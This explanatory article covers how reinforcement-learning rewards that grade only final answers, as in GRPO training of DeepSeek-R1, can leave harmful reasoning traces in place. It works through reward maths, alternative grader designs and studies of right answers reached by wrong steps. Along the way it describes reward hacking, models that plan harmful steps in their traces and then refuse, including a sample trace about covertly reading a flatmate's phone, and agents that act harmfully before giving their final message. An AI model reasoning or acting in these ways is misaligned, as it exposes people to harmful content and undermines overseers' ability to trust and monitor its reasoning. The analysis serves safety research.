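# Why rewards on final answers miss unsafe reasoning in language models

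## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known one, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For most reasoning models the score depends on the final answer, so a model can write something harmful in its working, finish with a harmless answer and still get full marks. Researchers have measured how often this happens, and several groups have tried grading the working too.

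### Trace and answer

Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought, or a trace. Whatever comes after it is the answer, and only formatting separates the two. DeepSeek-AI trained its models to put one marker before the trace and another after it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, shows this layout in a toy example that asks what 1 plus 2 makes.

| Part of the response | Content |
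|---|---|
| Trace | A note that the task is to find a sum, then "Adding these two numbers together, 1 plus 2 equals 3." |
| Answer | A short solution for the user, with the advice to "simply add the two numbers together" and a 3 in a box |

Real traces are far longer. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. The model writes the trace and the answer in the same way, one token at a time and with the same weights, so training that changes the weights can change both.

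### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

DeepSeek-AI trained a sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, which makes it a clean example. For each question, training goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 separate responses. Sampling involves chance, so they differ.
2. A grader gives each response a number, the reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average of the 16.
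4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of above-average responses become more likely, and those of below-average responses less likely.

The company ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions in each. Over that time, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had no human-written solutions to copy at this stage.

This method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper on a mathematics model. The older standard method needed a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward a half-written response would earn. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average as the yardstick. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

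$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage means that training reinforces the response, and a negative one means that training suppresses it. The algorithm also limits how far one update can push a response's probability, and a penalty holds the model near a reference copy of itself.

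Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right response then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 score the same, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal. Programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage also depends on how the standard deviation is computed. If the program divides by 15 instead of 16 when it averages the squared deviations, the +1.73 becomes +1.68.

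Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly vary. When only one response in 16 is right, for example, its advantage rises to +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight as a bias and describes a variant that leaves out the division. That variant gives less weight to hard questions with a few right answers, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

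The most important detail for unsafe reasoning is that *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in a response when the grader returns one reward per response. In the example above, each token of a correct response gets +1.73, including thousands of trace tokens that the grader may never have read.

### What the grader reads and what it returns

How much of the response the grader reads is a separate design choice from how many numbers the training algorithm receives, though the two are easy to confuse.

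The accuracy reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an answer-only reward. For a mathematics problem, a rule compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, a program runs the model's solution against tests. DeepSeek-AI added a format reward, which checks that the markers around the trace are present but does not evaluate the text between them.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 itself with a wider mix of rewards. A neural network scored the helpfulness of the final summary only, to interfere less with the reasoning. A safety grader gave a single score to the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek-AI had trained this grader on 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe". The company also gave a small reward for keeping the trace in one language, which it computed by counting words. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore not trained with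 answer-only rewards alone, although DeepSeek-AI used the helpfulness and safety graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the model's second round of reinforcement learning.

A process reward model scores each step of the trace separately. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer define a step as anything from a single token to a whole segment of text. Coarse steps make training data easier to prepare, while fine steps allow closer control but need more computation. In the step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A low-scoring step therefore lowers the advantage of its own tokens and all earlier ones, but not of later ones.

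*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge scores whether the trace assesses the safety of the request, whether the trace and answer are free of malicious content, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether the answer is useful. A weighted sum combines the four scores, so the training algorithm still receives a single number, called a scalar reward. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) instead introduces DuoAlign, which computes two separate rewards. The reward for the answer's tokens is based on the answer alone, while the reward for the trace's tokens is based on the whole response. If a safe answer follows an unsafe trace, the answer gets +0.6 and the trace gets −0.4.

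| Design | What the grader reads | What the training algorithm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward in *DeepSeek-R1* | Answer | One number |
| Safety reward in *DeepSeek-R1* | Whole response | One number |
| Sun and colleagues | Whole response, with four scores | One number, their weighted sum |
| *One Model, Two Modes* | Answer for one reward, whole response for the other | Two numbers |
| Step-by-step GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | Each step | One number per step |

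If a grader reads only the answer, none of its scores depend on the trace, even if it returns ten of them for correctness, tone, length and so on. Even if it reads the trace too, adding its scores together can hide a difference between the trace and the answer.

### Why developers settled on answer-only rewards

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train AI agents, describes a move from process rewards towards outcome rewards. Developers reward outcomes mainly because checking a final answer costs very little and, in mathematics or programming, is objective. But not all mathematics can be checked so reliably. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its training set because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, and kept to problems whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation.

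Grading the reasoning trace looked much worse than grading the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. A learned grader can also lead to reward hacking, where the model finds responses that score well without being good. Even careful human labelling produces errors, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a well-known set of human-graded reasoning steps. But in the same paper's own comparison, step scores gave better results than answer scores, so the evidence on grading steps was mixed.

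Because DeepSeek-AI worried about reward hacking, it avoided all neural graders for reasoning tasks, including those that score only outcomes. It also left the reasoning trace ungraded because it hypothesized that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) likewise noted that the training rewarded correct answers and did not teach the model to follow reasoning examples chosen by people. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still defines its reward this way, as 1 for a final answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for anything else.

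These arguments apply only partly to safety. There is no reference answer that a rule could compare a refusal with, so a safety grader is usually already a language model, with the weaknesses that DeepSeek-AI wanted to avoid. Giving this grader the trace as well as the answer mainly adds some computation, though judging the trace correctly is still difficult.

### Two kinds of unsafe reasoning

"Unsafe reasoning" covers two things, and graders that check for only one can miss the other. For example, a user might ask how to read a flatmate's private messages without the flatmate noticing.

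A harmful trace contains harmful content or plans to comply with a harmful request. For example, a trace might read: "The phone charges in the kitchen overnight, so that is the time to pick it up. Mark the messages as unread afterwards. But this invades someone's privacy, so I should decline." The model then politely refuses in its answer. This response is a mismatch because its trace and answer differ in safety.

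A risk-blind trace does not identify why the request is dangerous, whether or not the trace itself contains anything harmful. For the same request, it might be: "The user has not said which phone this is. Menus differ between models, so I cannot give exact steps." The answer is again a refusal, and nothing in the trace would help a snooper, but the trace never mentions the flatmate's privacy. If the user names the phone, the only stated reason for refusing no longer applies.

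Sun and colleagues require both the reasoning trace and the answer to be free of malicious content, and the trace must also state explicitly whether the request has malicious intent. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why checking for harmful content is not enough. A trace that goes along with a harmful request but gives no explicit instructions can still get a moderately positive safety score, such as 0.3. The paper's method therefore multiplies that score by a second one, which is higher the earlier the trace shows awareness of the risk. If the trace never shows it, the second score is zero, so the combined score is zero even when the wording is harmless.

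Risk-blindness is the more debatable of the two faults, because a risk-blind trace is mostly a sign that the model may handle the next request unsafely, whereas the text of a harmful trace is itself harmful.

### Why the trace matters when the answer is safe

People may read it. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can see the whole trace, and a refusal at the end does not remove the details above it. Sun and colleagues name this exposure as a basic risk of reasoning models. (Later tests of open models put figures on how often it occurs.)

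An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, may also act before it gives its final message. Sang and colleagues describe systems that alternate between reasoning and calls to outside tools, and newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, that learned to call tools as part of their reasoning. If such a model sends an email or deletes a file halfway through, a harmless final message does not undo the action, and a grader that reads only that message will miss it.

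The trace also affects the answer, because a language model generates each token from all the text before it, including the trace. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a safety study of DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, found that the thinking process usually determines whether the final answer is safe, and that models refuse when they conclude in the trace that a request is unsafe. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores traces and answers separately, found a correlation of about −0.95 between how well models recognise the user's intent in their traces and how risky their answers are. This correlation is very strong, but it cannot establish that the trace causes the answer, because good safety training might improve both independently.

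*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) offers evidence for that more sceptical reading. It found that models often remain strongly biased towards their initial decision, even where parts of the trace look like real deliberation. To the extent that this holds, a reward that improves the wording of the trace may not change the answer. The risks from readers and from agents acting midway exist either way.

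## The argument, worked through on four sampled responses

Suppose a model in training receives the request about the flatmate's messages and writes four responses. Two of the reasoning traces are safe because they describe the invasion of privacy and contain no instructions. The other two are harmful because they contain a plan for when to pick up the phone. In each pair, one response ends in a refusal and the other in instructions for the user. An answer-only grader returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for instructions.

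| Response | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Refusal | 1 | +1 |
| B | Harmful | Refusal | 1 | +1 |
| C | Harmful | Harmful | 0 | −1 |
| D | Safe | Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Since every token in a response has the same advantage, training reinforces B's plan for getting hold of the phone as strongly as A's thoughts about privacy. It also makes D's trace less likely, although nothing was wrong with that trace.

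On balance, this group neither encourages nor discourages either kind of trace. The advantages of the harmful traces in B and C are +1 and −1, which average to zero, as do those of the safe traces in A and D. But in a group of two As and two Cs, both harmful traces would get −1 and both safe ones +1, even though the reward would still depend only on the final answers. The effect on traces therefore depends on how often each kind leads to a refusal.

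### When all four responses refuse

If all four responses end in a refusal, two after safe traces and two after harmful ones, each gets a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't make the harmful traces less likely.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, call this advantage collapse and calculate how often it happens. If the model refuses a given request with probability p, a group of G responses contains both refusals and harmful answers with probability

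$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 16 responses, the probability is 81% when p is 0.9, 15% when p is 0.99 and 1.6% when p is 0.999. As a model learns to refuse a request, the reward has less influence on how it reasons about that request.

Chen and colleagues were more worried about groups in which every response is unsafe. When they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with 0/1 safety rewards, half of the eight-response groups were like this and gave no signal either. GRPO uses only the reward differences within a group, so it treats four refusals the same as four harmful answers.

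Zero advantage does not quite mean that nothing changes. Besides the penalty that holds the model near its reference copy, many versions of GRPO have an entropy bonus that encourages variety. Chen and colleagues show that when all the responses within reach earn the same reward, these two terms alone pull the model towards probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

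where the two λs are the weights of the penalty and the bonus. Any bonus makes α less than 1, which flattens the distribution. They derive this for unsafe responses, but the algebra needs only equal rewards, so it covers a group of refusals too. Imagine a reference model that can write only two traces, a safe one with probability 80% and a harmful one with probability 20%. If the two weights are equal, α is 0.5 and the harmful trace rises to 33%. Without the bonus it stays at 20%. Real models have vastly more traces to choose from, but neither term favours the safe ones.

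The zero applies only to this group's direct effect. Updates from other requests can still change how the model reasons about this one, since all requests share the same weights.

### The general result

Four responses are one draw from the model. To see what training does on average, write x for the request, z for the trace and y for the answer. The model samples a trace with probability π(z|x) and then an answer with probability π(y|x,z). The grader returns r(x,y), which does not depend on z. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use the same setup for their experiments. The expected reward is

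$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\, r(x,y)$$

The inner sum is the average reward that the model earns once it has written z. Call it V(z). With a 0/1 reward for refusing, V(z) is simply the chance of a refusal after that trace. The product rule splits the gradient of J, the direction in which training moves the weights, into two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\, V(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\, r(x,y)\big]$$

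The part with V(z) changes which traces the model writes, and the other part changes what it answers after a given trace. Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from V(z) makes no difference on average. The probabilities of all traces add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. The expected gradient on the trace is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\,(V(z) - b)\big]$$

The content of the trace affects this formula only through V(z). A trace becomes more likely if refusals follow it more often than b, and less likely if they follow it less often. If two traces lead to refusals equally often, training treats them equally, even if one is about privacy and the other is a set of instructions.

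GRPO differs slightly from this formula. Its baseline is the group's mean, which includes the response's own reward, and this multiplies the average push by 1 − 1/G. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, a step Yan and Hewitt leave out, so the size of the push varies from group to group. But with 0/1 rewards, a trace's expected advantage still rises with V(z) and depends on nothing else about the trace.

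The method may still be meeting its own objective, which *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) writes as the probability that a verifier accepts the model's output. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises this probability above that of the reference model. But a model can raise its probability of refusing either by writing safer traces or by learning to refuse after harmful ones, and it gets the same reward in both cases.

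### How large the gap has to be

Nearly the same calculation can support answer-only rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. From this they prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

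Their formulas carry over to safety. Let p now be the share of safe traces, α the refusal rate after a safe trace and β the refusal rate after a harmful one. In large groups the average advantages are

$$\text{safe trace: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{harmful trace: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(μ(1 − μ)) for 0/1 rewards, where μ is the overall refusal rate. If α is larger than β, training favours safe traces even though no grader has read them, and the gap α − β determines how strongly.

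Two hypothetical models each write safe reasoning traces half the time and harmful ones the other half. Both refuse after 99% of their safe traces, but one refuses after 96% of its harmful traces and the other after only 40%.

| | 99% and 96% | 99% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in refusal rates | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Overall refusal rate | 97.5% | 69.5% |
| Share of refusals that follow a harmful trace | 49% | 29% |
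| Groups of 16 with nothing but refusals | 67% | 0.3% |
| Average advantage of a harmful trace in very large groups | −0.10 | −0.64 |
| Average advantage of a harmful trace in groups of 16 | −0.05 | −0.61 |

The reward discourages harmful traces in both models, but only about a twelfth as strongly in the model with the small gap. In that model, almost half of the refusals that training reinforces follow a harmful trace, and two thirds of the groups of 16 contribute nothing.

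The gap also changes during training, probably in different ways for mathematics and safety. Wen and colleagues expect it to widen, as good reasoning leads to right answers more reliably and lucky guesses become rarer. That is plausible for competition problems, where it is hard to reach a right answer from a wrong argument. But a model can refuse in one sentence after any trace, and the answer part of the gradient teaches it to do so after harmful ones. β then rises towards α, and the pressure on the traces fades.

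A simple model of this process gives a rough estimate of how much harmful reasoning remains after training. Suppose half of the traces are harmful at the start and safe traces always lead to a refusal. Training adjusts only two numbers: u, the log-odds of writing a safe trace, and v, the log-odds of refusing after a harmful one. If training follows the exact gradient, u − e⁻ᵘ and v − e⁻ᵛ rise by the same amount. When harmful answers have fallen to 1%, about 7% of traces are still harmful if the refusal rate after harmful traces started at 40%, and about 42% are if it started at 96%. The language model refuses 99% of the time in both cases, so a developer who looked only at answers could not tell them apart. The calculation ignores the weights that traces and answers share in a real model, where learning to refuse could also make the reasoning safer.

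Evidence on the size of the gap in real models is mixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around models' safeguards. As the traces became more harmful, the answers became less safe, and the models showed little ability to recover. That suggests a large gap, in which case an answer-only reward should work. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* finds that models often stick to their initial decision, which suggests a small gap.

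Results pooled over many prompts can also overstate the gap that GRPO uses, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model always recognises blunt requests and is always fooled by disguised ones. Harmful traces and harmful answers would be perfectly correlated over the whole test set. But all the responses to any one prompt would have the same outcome, so comparing them would provide no training signal.

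### When the reward fails and when it should work

The calculation gives four conditions for the failure:

1. The grader does not read the trace, so the trace can affect the reward only through the answer.
2. Whether the trace is safe hardly affects whether the answer is safe.
3. Answer rewards are saturated, meaning that nearly every response to a request gets the same score.
4. The harm lies in the trace itself, or in a step that the model has already taken, such as an email it sent partway through.

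These conditions need not all hold at once. If the grader ignores the trace, a small gap or saturated rewards will be enough to leave little training pressure against harmful traces. How much this matters depends on where the harm lies. If a model has no tools and nobody sees its traces, a harmful trace before a refusal may do no damage.

Saturation is common in finished models. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* tested Gemma4-8B, an open model from Google, on the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The model gave safe answers to 99.4% of them, but in 5.75% of its responses the trace or the answer was unsafe, but not both. Since only 0.6% of the answers were unsafe, at least 5% of the responses must have had an unsafe trace before a safe answer. If every request had the same 99.4% rate, about 90% of groups of 16 would contain only safe answers.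 An answer-only reward would therefore provide very little training signal, and the unsafe traces would probably survive further training with it.

The failure should not occur when harmful traces usually end in harmful answers and the model still gives both harmful and safe answers to the same request. These conditions are most likely early in safety training, so an answer-only reward may remove a lot of harmful reasoning at first and then stall. The failure also should not occur if the grader checks for the harm directly. An agent's outcome grader could inspect the outbox as well as the final message, and the unwanted email would then lower the score without anyone reading the trace.

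Risk-blind traces are harder to correct this way. The trace about the unnamed phone leads to a refusal, so it scores well. Unless the training set contains variants of the request that name the phone, V(z) will be high and training will reinforce the trace.

These predictions come from a formula, and experiments can test them by training models with and without a reward on the trace. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment* does this by comparing its method, SARA, with RECAP, an earlier method that rewards only the answer. Sun and colleagues compare one safety score with four.

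### Reading the trace but returning one number

Now suppose a grader reads the whole response, gives one point for a safe trace and one for a safe answer, and adds them. A scores 2, B and D score 1, and C scores 0. The mean is 1, so B and D both have an advantage of zero. Adding the points loses the distinction the grader made between a refusal after harmful reasoning and harmful instructions after safe reasoning.

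This fault is separate from not reading the trace, as the saturated group shows. If the group has three responses like A and one like B, all four refuse, so the answer-only grader gives them equal scores and provides no signal. The grader that gives one point for the answer and one for the trace scores them 2, 2, 2 and 1, so B's advantage is −1.73. Training then pushes against B's harmful trace, even though it receives only one number per response. It also pushes against B's refusal, because the same −1.73 applies to the answer's tokens.

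Unequal weights break the tie but bring back part of the old problem. With weights of 0.7 for the answer and 0.3 for the trace, B's advantage in the original group of four is +0.53 and D's is −0.53. In that group, B's harmful trace gets a positive advantage whenever the answer has the larger weight, and D's harmful answer gets one whenever the trace does.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this loss of information in general in *GDPO*. In their smallest example, the model writes two responses and two graders each give 0 or 1, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. Six combinations of totals are possible, but GRPO turns them into only two patterns of advantages. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, −0.71 and +0.71, although the better response satisfied only one grader in the first case and both in the second. (The values are not −1 and +1 because they divide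 by one less than the group size when calculating the standard deviation.) Leaving out the division by the standard deviation separates these two cases, but in larger groups it recovers few of the lost distinctions.

Their remedy, GDPO, normalises the rewards separately within the group before adding them. Totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. In training runs on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO did better than GRPO throughout. For example, a small DeepSeek-R1 model had up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME problems with GDPO. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves the general result that adding rewards before normalising gives the same advantage to every combination with the same weighted sum. Normalising them separately generally avoids this.

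Separate normalisation does not always distinguish B from D. For the four responses above, the trace scores become +1, −1, −1 and +1, the answer scores become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and B and D both still add up to zero. In a group with one A, two Bs and one D, each B gets −0.42 and D gets −0.73. D scores lower because harmful answers are rarer than harmful traces in that group, not because the method accounts for which response is worse.

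A designer who knows which is worse can make the reward reflect that. Liu and colleagues recommend counting one reward only if another has reached a threshold. They found that raising a reward's weight often fails when another goal is much easier, because the model still optimizes for the easier one. That could well apply here, since declining is easier than reasoning safely. The table shows how the four responses score under their rule and under a stricter one that multiplies the two scores.

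| Response | Answer only | Sum of trace and answer | Trace counts only if the answer is safe | Product of trace and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe trace, refusal | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| B: harmful trace, refusal | +1.00 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| C: harmful trace, harmful answer | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| D: safe trace, harmful answer | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

The threshold rule puts D well below B, as most developers would want, but B's harmful trace still gets a small positive advantage. The product suppresses every mismatch, but it treats B no better than C. In all four columns, a response's trace and answer share one advantage, so no rule of this kind can reinforce B's refusal while suppressing its trace. Doing both requires separate advantages for the two parts, as in DuoAlign.

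### The theorem on outcome and process supervision

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare outcome supervision, which gives one reward for a whole sequence, with process supervision, which gives one for each step. They prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps and given good enough data coverage. This result in learning theory seems to conflict with the argument so far, because it might suggest that grading traces is unnecessary.

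Their setting is a sequence of H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h the system is in a state s_h and takes an action a_h, which has a true reward r*(s_h, a_h). Process data record all H of these rewards. Outcome data record only their total:

$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

The proof turns outcome data into process data:

1. Split the recorded sequences into two halves.
2. On one half, find the step-reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals.
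3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
4. Run any standard learning algorithm for recorded data on the result.

For a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the filled-in rewards misjudge its expected total by at most about

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of sequences, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so. If everything else stays the same, doubling the horizon requires eight times as much data.

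The fitted rewards could be too high at one step and too low at another and still add up to the right total. The proof limits such errors using the fact that many sequences pass through the same state. If the errors before that state varied a lot between sequences, the errors after it could not cancel them every time, and some totals would be wrong.

This theorem differs from the safety problem because it assumes that R is the sum of all the true step rewards, so a harmful step lowers the total by definition. If a safe trace and a safe answer each earn one point, the four responses total 2, 1, 0 and 1. Given enough totals of this kind, the method could learn that a harmful trace lowers the total by a point. The answer-only grader instead records 1, 1, 0 and 0. The method would accurately recover the rewards that fit these labels, which are one point for a safe answer and nothing for a safe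 trace.

Jia and colleagues thus solve a problem of sparse feedback, where the total score includes the value of every step and the learner has to work out how much each step contributed. If the final score leaves out the harm in the trace, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The theorem is more favorable for merged scores. B and D have the same total, but a learner could recover separate values for the trace and the answer from many responses. GRPO just uses the total. Even a learner that recovered the separate values would rank B and D equally if its goal remained the sum of the two values.

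The same limit applies to step scores that developers generate automatically from outcomes. One common method stops at some point in the reasoning, lets the model finish many times from there and records the average final reward. Jia and colleagues prove that using the change in this average from one step to the next as a step reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the average itself can lead to a worse one, which in their counterexample falls short by at least a third of the maximum total reward. If the final reward is for refusing, however, the change in the average measures only how much a step changes the chance of a refusal, and no grader judges whether the step is harmful. For a model that refuses 99% of the time whatever it has written, a step that plans how to take the phone scores about zero.

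Language models also fit the theorem's other assumptions poorly. When each action is a token and the state is all the text so far, hardly any two sequences pass through the same state. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole sequences. If a new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the old one did, the ratio C is about 10⁴¹ and the bound is useless. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded data, while GRPO keeps sampling new responses. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to learners that collect their own data, again assuming that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. It presents an algorithm that is efficient under a similar coverage condition, but also a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback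 as the number of reward parameters grows.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much recorded data each kind of label requires. When the outcome is the sum of H step rewards, each worth up to one point, outcome labels need on the order of H⁴ sequences and step labels H³. For a task of 100 steps, outcome labels therefore need roughly 100 times as many. If the outcome is instead 1 only when every step succeeds, the number of sequences needed can grow as 2ᴴ, and their bound exceeds 260,000 at 20 steps.

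A safety grader that reads the whole response and passes it only if every step is safe has this form. The bound describes a worst case, in which almost all recorded sequences fail, so the labels carry almost no information. The labels would be much more informative for a model that already passes fairly often.

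## Mathematics: correct answers reached by wrong steps

Researchers first compared rewards for answers with rewards for reasoning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each step. A reward based only on the final answer gives full credit to a correct answer that follows a wrong step, just as it does to a refusal that follows a harmful reasoning trace.

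### The first comparison, on school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) gives an example from a model whose reinforcement learning had rewarded only final answers. The question is how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model worked out 6 masks a day and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but one of its steps was the nonsensical statement that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

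To measure how common such steps are, the team at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers and worked solutions. They either gave a 70-billion-parameter language model five worked examples in its prompt or trained it to imitate the human solutions. They count imitation as process supervision because the model learns from every step a person wrote.

Some versions then went through a simpler kind of reinforcement learning than GRPO. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that passed a test. In the answer-only version, a solution passed if its final answer was right. In other versions, a reward model picked the best solution or the best next step. The team built two reward models:

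- The outcome reward model predicts, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. Its training labels come from final answers alone.
- The process reward model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct. Its training labels come from people.

Both of these graders read the steps, so even the outcome reward model differs from a rule that looks only at the answer.

To create the human labels, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo. Every step before the mistake was labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Annotators also checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each main version to see how many contained a wrong step.

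| Training | How one of 96 test solutions was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then answer-only rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, then answer-only rewards | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
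| Five examples, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Answer-only rewards produced about as many correct final answers as imitation and needed far less human writing, but many more of those correct answers were reached by wrong steps. The exact rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8%, for instance, is an average over annotators. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

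The paper's abstract reports that reasoning errors among right answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4% overall, but this fall does not measure the effect of step labels. The 14.0% is for PaLM, an earlier and larger model that other researchers had only prompted with examples. The 3.4% is for a version that was trained to imitate human solutions and then trained against the outcome reward model, which was itself trained without human step labels. The two versions with a process reward model reached 3.5% and 3.8%. On 200 solutions, the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution.

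The outcome reward model did so well because it had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. A grader trained on refusals could learn to tell safe steps from harmful ones only to the extent that harmful steps lead to harmful answers.

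### Eight hundred thousand human labels

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with far more labels and on MATH, a harder dataset than GSM8K. To build the PRM800K dataset, human labellers rated about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative step.

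Most of the labelled solutions had wrong answers but high ratings from the process reward model in use at the time. Labelling these solutions uses human time efficiently, because each must contain a mistake that the model missed. But as a result, only 14% of the solutions in the full PRM800K dataset reach the right answer, so relatively few could be examples of right answers reached by wrong steps.

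OpenAI then trained a model based on GPT-4 to predict the label after each step. To score a whole solution, it multiplied the predicted probabilities that the steps are correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. If one step drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, whereas the average would still be 0.89. The product slightly penalizes longer solutions, because each extra step multiplies the score by a number below 1.

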